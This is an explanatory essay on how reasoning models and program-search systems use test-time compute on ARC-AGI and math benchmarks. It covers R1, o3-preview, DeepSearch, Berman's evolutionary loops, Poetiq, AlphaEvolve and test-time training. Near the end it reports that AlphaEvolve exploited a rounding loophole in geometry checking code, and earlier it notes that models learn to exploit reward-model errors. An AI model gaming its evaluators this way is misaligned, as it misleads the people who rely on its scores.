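Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right responses more probable and the tokens in the wrong ones less probable. Checking and backtracking aren't rewarded directly, so training makes them more common only if the chains that contain them reach the right answer more often.

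During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. At one point, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. In DeepSeek's example, an intermediate version of the model tried to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x by squaring both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, wrote "Wait, wait", and began again from the original equation.

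The finished model, R1, writes more on harder problems. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for simple problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. It solved 61.8% of them using 8,793 tokens on average, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% using 711. Taking a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o responses barely raised its score, even though the responses total about 11,400 tokens, more than the average R1 chain. DeepSeek argues that this is because independent samples can't build on one another. That is plausible, but R1 also had far more training on such problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking.

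Chollet and colleagues interpret a chain of thought as a program written in natural language, and a longer chain as one with more room to explore and check. In one excerpt, Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that its solution broke a requirement of the puzzle and went back to look for other arrangements. But Chollet and colleagues also note that the higher reasoning modes write more even when the task doesn't need it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same task, more than 1,400 times as many.

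Backtracking in text is also unreliable. DeepSeek reports that R1 sometimes gets stuck in a wrong line of reasoning, which fits the earlier experiments where models often failed to recover from a bad opening. A tree search can return to a state that doesn't contain the mistake, whereas a reasoning model has to notice the mistake and then ignore it.

### The o3-preview test

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its first reasoning model, o1, on 20 December 2024. The same day, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks published its test of an early version, now known as o3-preview, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It used 100 unpublished ARC-AGI-1 tasks and, at OpenAI's direction, two levels of compute:

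| Samples per task | Score | Tokens for all 100 tasks | Estimated cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 | 1.3 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 | 13.8 |

GPT-4o had scored 5%, and o1 had scored no more than 32%. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. Some of the improvement may therefore come from familiarity with the format.

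The dollar figures are estimates that have changed several times. Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, a repost of a news article, gives the original estimate for the smaller run as $17 to $20 per task. In March 2025, ARC Prize began basing the estimates on the price of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI model, which raised them about tenfold. In December 2025, it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gives the figures in the table. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.

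Dividing the token counts by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs. The larger run used about 172 times the compute because it drew more samples, not because it wrote longer chains. The rise from 75.7% to 87.5% therefore came from repeated sampling, together with some rule for choosing among the samples. ARC Prize's report doesn't describe that rule.

### Was there a tree search inside o3?

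François Chollet, who created the benchmark, proposed an explanation in the same report. In his view, an ordinary language model stores a huge number of small programs, and a prompt retrieves one of them. It fails on unfamiliar tasks because it can't combine these programs into a new one. He conjectured that o3 could combine them because it searched through possible chains of thought at test time, perhaps much as AlphaZero searches through moves, with a second model evaluating the candidates.

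He presented this as speculation. His evidence was that larger models of the older kind had barely improved on ARC-AGI-1, and that o3 used tens of millions of tokens on a single task, which he attributed to a search through a huge number of paths. But the 57 million tokens per task in the larger run came from 1,024 samples of about 56,000 tokens each, and OpenAI had chosen the number of samples. A single chain can reach 56,000 tokens without any search outside it. DeepSeek, for example, allowed R1-Zero up to 65,536 tokens per response late in its training.

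Chollet also expected this kind of search to have two weaknesses. A model has to judge each chain of thought, because a computer can't run it like code, and that model may be wrong on unfamiliar tasks. He also thought o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had labelled, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing against itself.

Earlier that month, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, had made the opposite case about o1 in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. He had first assumed that o1 used a verifier to choose each reasoning step at test time. He now argued that all the searching happened during reinforcement learning, when the model tried many responses and learned from the successful ones, and that at test time o1 wrote one long chain.

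The main evidence against Lambert was an OpenAI chart in which o1's accuracy rose with test-time compute. The chart suggested that OpenAI could adjust the compute directly, for example by changing the number of branches in a search. Lambert pointed out that OpenAI could have produced the same chart with ordinary sampling, by sampling many responses to each question, grouping them by length, and plotting the accuracy of each group. The shape of the curve is also inconclusive. ARC Prize reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt found the same steady gain for each multiplication of compute when he had GPT-4o write up to 2,048 separate programs per task.

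OpenAI's public statements support Lambert. The o1 announcement, which he quotes, describes a model that learns through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes and try a different approach when the current one fails. The summary of Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* mentions chains of thought and backtracking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said that the o models were still "just" language models and that o3 was better than o1 because of more reinforcement learning. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reported a further tenfold increase in both training compute and reasoning at test time. Kowatek quotes Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind, who went further and called combining search with current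 reinforcement learning a "dead end".

These statements describe the model, but they don't explain how the test produced an answer from 1,024 samples. Chollet may have been right that something evaluated the finished chains, even if he was wrong about a tree search inside each one.

ARC Prize has since moved closer to Lambert's view. In its analysis of DeepSeek's models, it calls its earlier account of o1 and o3 speculation and lists o1, at its low and medium settings, as a system with no search. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the o3 released in April 2025 is a different model from o3-preview and has less test-time compute. The released model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and 53% at medium, and ARC Prize still described accounts of how it works as speculation. Because the two models differ, tests of the released o3 can't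 show how o3-preview worked.

The best evidence that one chain is enough comes from R1-Zero, which was trained using only rewards for finished responses. Lambert had expected o1's training to also need language models to find where a chain went wrong and write a corrected continuation. R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to check its work and backtrack without this help or tree search, though OpenAI may have trained o1 differently.

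### Why DeepSeek dropped tree search

DeepSeek tried the AlphaZero approach early in R1's development. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model marked off its reasoning steps with tags, and Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a pre-trained value model, looked for answers to a set of questions. DeepSeek then trained both models on the results and repeated the process, so that each round of search would start with better models.

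The language model could continue a text in far more ways than a chess player can move, so DeepSeek limited the number of continuations at each node. The search then tended to get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning because the better ones were not among the few it had sampled. DeepSeek also found it hard to train a value model that could judge individual steps, and the search could only be as good as that model's scores because they guided every step. In AlphaZero, the value network improved from round to round and the search improved with it, but DeepSeek could not reproduce this with text.

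It also decided against process reward models because it is hard to say where one reasoning step ends, and harder to label each step as right or wrong at scale. The language model would also learn to exploit the reward model's errors, and retraining the reward model to prevent this would take more compute and complicate training.

DeepSeek gives no figures for these attempts, so this is an experienced team's account, not a measured comparison. It cautions that its failures don't prove the methods can't work. It accepts that tree search with a trained value model can improve answers at test time, but objects to using search as the main way to train a model.

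### Running several chains in parallel

A reasoning model can also write several chains and choose among them, which makes the whole process a form of test-time search. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems with one chain and 86.7% with a majority vote. At least one of 64 chains was right on 90.0%, so the vote found most of the available right answers. The smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output gained much more from voting:

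| Model | One chain | Majority vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 52.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 83.3% |

With 64 votes, the 7-billion-parameter model did better than R1 did with one chain. Voting helped GPT-4o little, probably because its right answers were seldom the most common ones. Voting doesn't work directly for essays and long proofs, so the system needs either a verifier to pick a chain or a model that reads all the chains and writes a combined answer.

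The advantage of parallel chains over a single longer one is speed. In the o3-preview test, the larger run used 170 times as many tokens as the smaller one but took only about 11 times as long, because many samples ran at the same time.

### Tree search during training

At about the time DeepSeek reported its failure, researchers at Microsoft got a similar loop to work on a smaller scale. In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Monte Carlo tree search to write step-by-step solutions to 747,000 mathematics problems, and trained a small language model and a step verifier on them. They repeated this for four rounds, using the improved models to run each new search. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), each step contained both an explanation and Python code, and the system ran the code to check the step. Running the code gave the search a more objective signal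 than a value model's score, although code that runs can still implement the wrong idea.

rStar-Math, which uses tree search at test time, raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 58.8% to 90.0% on MATH and solved 8 of 15 AIME problems (53.3%). R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of the same size, reached 92.8% on MATH-500 and 55.5% on AIME 2024 with a single chain. The test sets may not match exactly, and the distilled model was trained on 800,000 examples from a much stronger model, while rStar-Math had no such teacher. Still, tree search seems unnecessary for anyone who can distill a strong reasoning model.

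*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) is a later attempt that uses the search tree only in training. It started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had nearly stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues reasoned that ordinary sampling seldom finds a right answer to the hardest problems, so the model has no successes to learn from.

The program first selects hard problems by having the model attempt each problem four times and keeping those with a success rate below 25%, meaning all four attempts failed. It then builds a search tree for each one, in which the model writes several candidates for each next step until it reaches an answer or the maximum depth. A checker compares the finished answers with the known one and assigns +1 to a right answer and −1 to a wrong or incomplete one.

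If no answer is right, the program picks the wrong solution the model was most confident in, as measured by the average uncertainty of its token choices. It does this because a confident mistake is likely to be one the model makes often, which training can correct. When Wu and colleagues chose a random wrong solution, the final model's average accuracy was 62.09% instead of 62.95%.

The program then passes the result back up the path, giving later steps more of the reward or penalty. Step i of a solution with l steps receives the final reward multiplied by i/l or 0.1, whichever is larger. In a correct 20-step solution, the first step receives 0.1 and the tenth 0.5. If a wrong solution later passes through a step with a positive value, the program does not change that value, because the step has led to a right answer at least once.

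Standard Monte Carlo tree search would now walk down from the root again. DeepSearch compares all the unexpanded nodes in the tree at once and expands the one with the highest priority:

priority = 0.4 × tanh(average value of the parent) + 0.01 × √(depth / maximum depth)

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A node at a quarter of the maximum depth whose parent averages 0.5 has a priority of 0.19, of which 0.185 comes from the parent's average and 0.005 from the node's depth. Depth has so little weight that it mostly breaks ties between nodes whose parents have similar averages.

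On 1,200 extremely hard problems, the average reward of the solutions was −0.82 with the standard selection rule and −0.65 with the new one. Since every reward is +1 or −1, about 9% of solutions were right under the standard rule and about 18% under the new one. Each tree still took about 18 minutes to build, so the program searches only on problems that the model can't otherwise solve.

The last stage is a training step similar to GRPO, but it uses a separate value for each reasoning step, while GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. After each phase, the program tests the model again and drops the problems it can now solve. If a search has already found a correct solution to a remaining problem, the program reuses that solution alongside some fresh attempts instead of searching again.

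The trained model answers with one ordinary chain. These are its average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, along with those of the starting model and of the same model after more reinforcement learning of the usual kind:

| Additional training | GPU hours | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.70% |
| 325 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning | 326 | 61.78% |
| 785 steps | 789 | 62.08% |
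| 1,875 steps | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| 50 steps of DeepSearch | 330 | 62.95% |

DeepSearch beat the longest ordinary run with less than a fifth of the compute. Wu and colleagues also claim a 72-fold gain in efficiency over the training of the starting model, which took 24,000 GPU hours, but DeepSearch needed that model and improved on its accuracy by only 1.25 percentage points. Adding tree search to training didn't help by itself. A first version with a simpler rule for updating the values scored 60.27%, lower than the starting model. Accuracy rose slightly above the starting model's, to 61.85%, only after Wu and colleagues revised the value updates and gave each step its own credit. The new selection rule, added last, raised accuracy from 62.32% to 62.95%, about half of the final gain. The first version's failure is consistent with DeepSeek's experience, although DeepSearch avoids one of DeepSeek's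 difficulties by checking finished answers against known ones instead of training a value model.

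## Searching for programs that can be run and checked

A reasoning model that backtracks relies only on its own judgement to decide that a step was wrong. If the model writes a program instead, a system can run the program and check the result. Every ARC task, for example, comes with demonstration pairs, so a system can run a candidate program on each input grid and compare the result with the known output grid. This check is fast, needs no reward model, and gives an exact score. The model can also use a failed run to see where its idea went wrong.

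However, the score is exact only for the demonstration pairs, because the system never sees the output grid it has to produce for the test input.

### One refinement loop, step by step

ARC Prize (2025) describes a refinement loop as a process that repeatedly turns one program into another, using feedback to bring it closer to a goal. In a puzzle invented to illustrate the steps, the grids are 3 by 3, 0 is an empty cell, and the other digits are colours. The unstated rule is that coloured cells fall down their column and stack at the bottom.

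The loop starts when the model reads the demonstration pairs and proposes a Python function that takes a grid and returns a grid. Suppose it writes one that moves every coloured cell to the bottom row, because no column in the first pair contains more than one coloured cell.

The system then runs the function on both pairs. It solves the first. In the second, two coloured cells share the left column, and the function writes one over the other:

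| Row | Input | Correct output | Function's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Middle | 0 0 4 | 3 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Bottom | 5 0 0 | 5 0 4 | 5 0 4 |

The error report, which comes next, shows that the function solved one of the two pairs and got eight of the nine cells right on the other. It left a 0 in the middle row of the left column, where there should be a 3. If the function had crashed, the report would contain Python's error message.

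For the revision, the model receives its old function and the report, which shows that the 3 has disappeared. It then writes a new function that collects the coloured cells of each column in order and places them at the bottom.

The last step is choosing which outputs to submit. The new function solves both pairs, so the loop stops and the system submits the function's output on the test input. The ARC rules allow two answers, so a system can also submit a second program's output if it differs from the first. If no program has solved every pair when the budget runs out, the system uses the ones that came closest.

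Counting correct cells is a much rougher guide than counting solved pairs. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports that the output grid has the same shape as the input in 69.8% of pairs in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set. If a rule changes 12 cells of a 20-by-20 grid, a program that returns the input unchanged gets 97% of the cells right without applying any of the rule.

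### Programs that fit every example and fail the test

Another function passes both pairs of the invented puzzle. It sorts the numbers in each column so that the largest ends up at the bottom, which works because the only column with two colours has a 3 above a 5. If a column of the test input has a 7 at the top and a 2 at the bottom, the correct output has the 7 resting on the 2, but the sorting function puts the 2 on top. Rerunning the two functions on the demonstration pairs won't show which is correct, so the system needs some other reason to prefer one, such as simplicity.

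A larger search finds more wrong programs that match every example pair. Suppose a wrong program has a one-in-five chance of matching any given pair by luck. With the usual three pairs, it matches all of them with probability 0.2³ = 0.8%, so about four of every 500 wrong programs pass the check. If the search has also found one right program, four of the five that pass are wrong. With two pairs, about 20 wrong programs pass, and with five pairs, usually none. In practice, more wrong programs probably pass, because language models repeat the same misconceptions, and a misconception that matches one pair is more likely than average to match the next. These wrong programs are largely why Sakana AI's multi-model search lost so many of its solved tasks when it had to choose two answers.

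Nguyen and Trinh faced the same ambiguity when they generated practice tasks. They kept a task only if its six pairs ruled out the obvious alternatives. Each of up to eight closely related rules, and every rule that differed from the true one in a single element, had to fail on at least two pairs. Twelve shortcut programs also had to fail, including one that returns the input unchanged and one that copies a demonstration output. The hidden ARC tasks have a weaker guarantee. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) states that at least two people solved each of them within two attempts. So the pairs are enough for someone who shares the puzzle maker's sense of which rules are natural, but an unnatural program may still fit them.

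A preference for simple programs is one way to approximate that sense. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) introduces AlexNot, a program search that uses no neural network. It looks for the programs that best compress the demonstration pairs, penalizing both errors and complexity. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation set, a strong result for a system that takes 30 seconds per task on an ordinary processor. Combined with NVARC, which won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. In Nguyen and Trinh's runs, the released NVARC model averaged 28.96% alone, with a standard deviation of 1.94 points across repeated runs of the same configuration. The gain from adding AlexNot is therefore small and could partly be luck.

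### From one program to a population

A single loop can get stuck on a bad first idea, as the repeated revisions in Sakana AI's experiments did. To avoid this, Jeremy Berman (2024), in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, borrowed from genetic algorithms by keeping many programs, discarding the weak ones, and generating new ones from the rest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the programs. The system ranked them first by how many demonstration pairs they solved completely, then by how many cells they got right in the other pairs. A program that merely copies its input therefore can't outrank one that solves a pair.

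The submitted version started with 50 programs, because that was enough for some of the easy tasks. If none of them solved every pair, the model wrote another 200. The system then evolved the programs in further generations:

| Generation | Parents | New programs per parent | New programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | – | 250 |
| 2 | best 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | best 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | best 5 | 5 | 25 |

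The model received each parent program with its results on the pairs and wrote revised versions. A parallel track combined several parents in one prompt, which brought the maximum to about 500 programs per task.

Berman added the second track because the ranking can eliminate useful ideas. Suppose that 30 programs solve the first two pairs, one program solves only the third, and none solves all three. If the ten best programs become parents, the program that solved the third pair is lost, and every later generation descends from programs that fail on that pair. The second track therefore includes the best programs for each pair, so that the model can see all the partial ideas together. Berman kept both tracks because the longer prompts take more compute and models attend less to each part of a long prompt.

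Berman's system scored 53.6% on the ARC-AGI-1 leaderboard for programs that may use the internet, where Ryan Greenblatt's GPT-4o programs had scored 43%. The two systems used different models, so the gap doesn't measure how much evolving programs over several generations helps. Berman tested this on 60 training tasks, with 200 model calls per task. One generation of 200 programs solved 42 tasks, and four generations of 50 solved 45, a difference that could easily be chance.

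The four-generation version solved 45 tasks, 26 with its first 50 programs and 19 with the 150 revisions in generations two to four. The other version solved 42 tasks with 200 independent programs. If its first 50 programs also solved about 26, the next 150 added about 16. Revision therefore seems slightly more useful than fresh sampling here, mostly on tasks where many programs were one or two cells away from the answer.

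### Instructions in English

Berman concluded that the rules of ARC-AGI-2 were often too intricate to express neatly in Python. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* (2025) describes a new version in which xAI's Grok 4 writes plain English instructions for turning an input grid into an output grid. A computer can't run English, so another copy of Grok 4 follows the instructions on each demonstration input, and the system compares the resulting grid with the known output.

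The model first writes 30 sets of instructions. If none of them solves every pair, it revises each of the best five separately, using a marked-up comparison of the wrong grids with the right ones. If that also fails, it reads five of the best together and writes five new ones, for a maximum of 40 sets. The system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 per task, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the previous best was 25%.

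With this change, the check is no longer exact. The model following the instructions may make a mistake, so a correct rule fails the check. If the instructions are vague, the model may also work out the rule from the grid it is given, then interpret the same words differently on the test input. Berman accepts this because the instructions can use a phrase like "the odd one out" without defining it. Comparison with a known grid still catches the model's most confident errors. For example, Berman says the model may still insist that an obviously lopsided object is symmetrical after 20 minutes of reasoning.

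Trelis's low score on ARC-AGI-2 was probably due more to the models available at the time than to the use of Python. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* reports that three months of work on programs for these tasks ended with a score of 1.67% on the semi-private set, or two tasks out of 120. This was some evidence that writing Python would not work for ARC-AGI-2, but later systems that wrote Python did far better.

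### Poetiq's loop around Gemini 3 Pro

The first of these successes came from Poetiq, a company that builds software around other developers' models. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, its solver directs a model to write code for each task, runs the code, checks the result and fixes the errors. It then combines several independent runs. ARC Prize tested the solver with Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025:

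| System | Accuracy | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | 54% | about $31 |

The gain of 23 percentage points is large, about 28 more puzzles out of 120, and Poetiq got it without changing any weights. Poetiq reports that the same software brought Claude Opus 4.5 to a similar accuracy at about $60 per task.

However, the loop costs about 38 times as much as the model alone. A fair test of the feedback would compare the loop with spending the same money on about 38 ordinary attempts, in which the model writes programs and only those that fit the pairs are kept. Without such a test, it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the revisions and how much from sampling with a good filter. ARC Prize adds that the refinement software it has seen is specific to one domain, and that this kind of improvement requires a model that already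 has the relevant knowledge and a task with checkable feedback.

### The 2026 competition

Poetiq's system called a commercial model over the internet, which the ARC Prize competition prohibits. Entries run offline on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and have at most twelve hours for 240 hidden tasks, an average of three minutes per task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* also requires prize winners to publish their code and sets a target of 85% on the private tasks.

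The scores come from three sets of 120 tasks. The public evaluation set is available to anyone. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set for the competition's public leaderboard during the contest and for testing commercial models. The private set determines the final ranking. The public leaderboard therefore uses hidden tasks, but teams can submit many times and keep the version that scores best on them. Nguyen and Trinh made 189 such runs. The best of five runs with one configuration scored 34.86%, while the average was 33.06%.

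ARC Prize published the final results on 4 December 2026. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. NVARC had won a year earlier with 24.03%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen also received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

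It is unclear from these scores whether the four teams updated weights on the hidden tasks or only searched for programs. Faisal credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which fits both, and doesn't describe any of the four ARC-AGI-2 systems. ARC Prize's account of a 2026 milestone prize gives some evidence about Tufa Labs. For the interactive ARC-AGI-3, the team had entered a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote and ran its own code, and the team credited its gains to better base models and image input, not to hand-built tools. But a system for interactive games is weak evidence of how the same team solved static puzzles. The winners had to publish their solutions, so the code should show which method each of the four teams used.

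### A coding agent on the competition's hardware

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one highly ranked system in detail and reports a score of 87.22% on the public leaderboard. That score is from the semi-private tasks, so it shouldn't be ranked with the private scores of Fields Model and the other winners.

Berman's system follows a fixed order in which the software asks the model for a program, runs it, and asks for a revision. Frieder uses a coding agent, so the model decides when to run code and reads the result before it continues. *Do LLMs have fluid intelligence?* gives a short example in which a model writes a function, tests it on the first demonstration pair and gets an error. The model then guesses that the puzzle might involve gravity and writes a second function, which passes the test. Because the model can run checks while it reasons,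 it can drop a wrong idea before the end of its chain of thought.

For each ARC-AGI-2 task, several agents build and test programs in separate workspaces, without seeing each other's work. As with separate reasoning chains, this makes them less likely to share a mistake. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate outputs. When two programs fit every example pair but give different outputs for the test input, running them can't show which is right, but the refiner can read both and judge which rule makes more sense.

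Most of Frieder's work went into fitting a large enough model on the machine. The system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters by Frieder's count and 125 billion by Nguyen and Trinh's. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, 176 billion parameters take up 352 gigabytes, but the four processors have only 96 gigabytes in total. The model is a mixture of experts, so each layer contains hundreds of alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. This keeps the computation per token low for the model's size, but all the experts have to stay in memory.

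Frieder reduced the memory by removing some of the experts and storing the rest at three bits per parameter. At that precision, even the full 176 billion parameters would take only 66 gigabytes. Such coarse rounding damages a model, so Frieder then trained the compressed version to reproduce the original's behaviour while the rounding was in effect.

Saving memory makes room for more agents, because each agent's session occupies memory while it runs. Using the same model, Nguyen and Trinh found that cutting the experts from 512 to 384 per layer increased the memory available for sessions from 0.55 million to 1.39 million tokens. Cutting them to 296, along with another saving, raised it to 1.96 million. If each session takes up 60,000 tokens, the full increase allows about 33 sessions at a time instead of about 9. Accuracy fell when they kept the experts that the model used most often, and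 their best list deliberately retained experts that handle program code.

Frieder's other changes save time. An agent often stops to run code, after which a standard server may have to reprocess the whole session. Frieder's version keeps the session ready while the code runs and moves part of the model's record of earlier text to main memory. A small model trained on earlier agent sessions also predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one.

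The system also records every session exactly, with the probability the model gave to each token. Frieder used these records for distillation and reinforcement learning, and one selected submission in each track ran with the resulting weights. The ARC-AGI-2 version loaded them at start-up, so this training took place before the run. The system as described searches for programs and doesn't train on each puzzle, but Frieder's explicit statement that no weights are trained on the test items covers only the ARC-AGI-3 version. In that version, the agents write confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files and consult them later. It scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard.

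A comparison with Nguyen and Trinh supports the title's claim that no single component explains the result. They ran the same model on the same kind of hardware, also with a tool for checking programs, but scored 56.67% on the semi-private tasks, about 30 points below Frieder. The difference must therefore come from how the agents work together, the compression, the training and the speed of the server, though neither paper's results show how much each contributed. Faisal reports a gap of the same size on ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test software and 100% with an adapter that carried its reasoning from one move to the next.

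Nguyen and Trinh tested a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, with a twelve-hour limit. Their four processors generated about 21 million tokens in that time, or about 62,000 for each test input, which was enough for one long chain of thought per input but not for a second of the same length. So they gave every input a long first attempt before any input got a second, and had the model write a program after each answer. The programs were short, and when one fitted the demonstration pairs, its output gave a second answer that was usually right. These changes, with some fine-tuning before the run, raised the score from 26.81% to 44.03%, slightly above the 42.36% that ARC Prize measured for the original model with no time limit. Most of the gain came from the changes in procedure.

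### The same loop on open problems

Program search also works outside puzzles wherever a computer can score the result. Case and Danger adapted AlexNot to find differential equations that fit sparse, noisy measurements, and recovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the best-known system of this kind, has also found new results (Novikov, Vũ et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

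The user of AlphaEvolve supplies a starting program and an evaluation function, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers. Google's Gemini models read some of the best earlier programs and propose edits to them. The system scores each edited program with the evaluation function and stores it in a database, from which it draws programs to edit in later prompts. This is close to Berman's design, except that AlphaEvolve's evaluation function measures the goal itself, while the demonstration pairs in an ARC task only partly specify it. AlphaEvolve therefore has no separate hidden test that a high-scoring program could fail.

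AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice over. It evolved a program that searches for such methods, rather than writing one directly, and scored each version of the program by the smallest number of multiplications it reached. Anyone can confirm the final method by multiplying it out. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. Google also used it to evolve a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, which recovered 0.7% of their computing capacity.

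The evaluation function can still fail to match the goal. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians who later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, reported that it was very good at finding loopholes in the checking code. In one geometry problem, certain points had to be the same distance apart, and the code accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny rounding error. AlphaEvolve placed many points in almost the same spot, where the code could not tell the distances apart.

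## Training on a task's own examples before answering

Test-time training fine-tunes the model on an ARC task's demonstration pairs so that its weights fit the rule better, rather than using the pairs to check programs. The model then writes the output grid directly. According to *ARC Prize 2024*, Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of the team MindsAI were the first to use this method on ARC tasks, in 2023. MindsAI kept its 2024 system private, so the fullest public account of the basic procedure comes from Akyürek and colleagues.

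### From three example pairs to 240 training items

An unmodified Llama model does badly on ARC puzzles, so Akyürek and colleagues first fine-tune it on puzzles of the same kind. Some come from RE-ARC, Michael Hodel's collection of programs that can generate endless new examples of the 400 public training tasks. Others come from 6,426 generator programs that GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote. The fine-tuned model is the starting point for every test task.

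Suppose a test task has three demonstration pairs, A, B and C, and one test input. The system doesn't have the answer for the test input, so it trains on the demonstration pairs, hiding one output at a time. This gives three practice tasks, in which the model predicts C's output given A and B, B's given A and C, and A's given B and C. Each has the same form as the real task, with one fewer demonstration pair.

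Three items are too few to train on, so the system augments them. A grid has eight orientations: the original, three rotations and four reflections. With ten colour swaps for each orientation, the count is

3 held-out pairs × 8 orientations × 10 colour swaps = 240 training items

Every grid within an item gets the same change, so the rule still holds in an altered form. If coloured cells fall to the bottom in the original puzzle, they fall to the left after a quarter turn clockwise. Colour swaps also eliminate some false rules, such as the column-sorting function that fitted both pairs of the falling-cells puzzle. After a swap that turns 3 into 8 and 5 into 2, the correct output has an 8 above a 2, but sorting puts the 2 above the 8.

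The real system also shifts grids by up to four cells, doubles their size and shuffles the order of the examples, then keeps at most 250 items per task. It trains on each item twice, in batches of two, so 240 items take 240 gradient steps. These steps update only a LoRA adapter of rank 128.

The loss for one practice task adds up the model's errors on the output grids:

loss = −ln p(y_test | x₁, y₁, …, x_K, y_K, x_test) − Σ ln p(y_k | x₁, y₁, …, x_k), for k = 2 to K

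Each x is an input grid, each y is an output grid, K is the number of pairs that the practice task still shows, and p is the probability that the model gives to the whole correct grid. When the task shows A and B and hides C, the loss has one term for predicting C's output after seeing A and B, and another for predicting B's output after seeing only A. The sum starts at 2 because nobody can infer the rule before seeing an example. If the model gives these outputs probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is 1.61 + 2.30 = 3.91. If training raises the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.5, the loss falls to 0.22 + 0.69 = 0.91.

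With the adapter in place, the model answers the real test input for several rotated or flipped versions of the task and for different orders of the examples. The system undoes the rotation or flip on each answer, then votes in two rounds. The first round keeps the three most common grids within each version, and the second picks the two most common grids overall as the system's two attempts. The system then discards the adapter and returns to the fine-tuned model for the next task.

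### What each ingredient adds

Akyürek and colleagues tested the parts of the method by removing them one at a time. They used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 80 public validation tasks from ARC, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, with ten examples of each. Text can't be rotated or recoloured, so the only augmentation for BIG-Bench Hard was to shuffle the ten examples 40 times.

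| Version | ARC tasks solved, of 80 | BIG-Bench Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no per-task training | 5 | 50.5% |
| Full method | 29 | 57.8% |
| Training on single pairs instead of practice tasks | 18 | 51.5% |
| No rotations, colour swaps or similar changes | 13 | – |
| No shuffling of the examples | – | 55.7% |
| Loss on the held-out output only | 26 | 54.4% |
| Loss on the inputs as well as the outputs | – | 55.9% |
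| One adapter shared by all tasks | 22 | above 57.8% |

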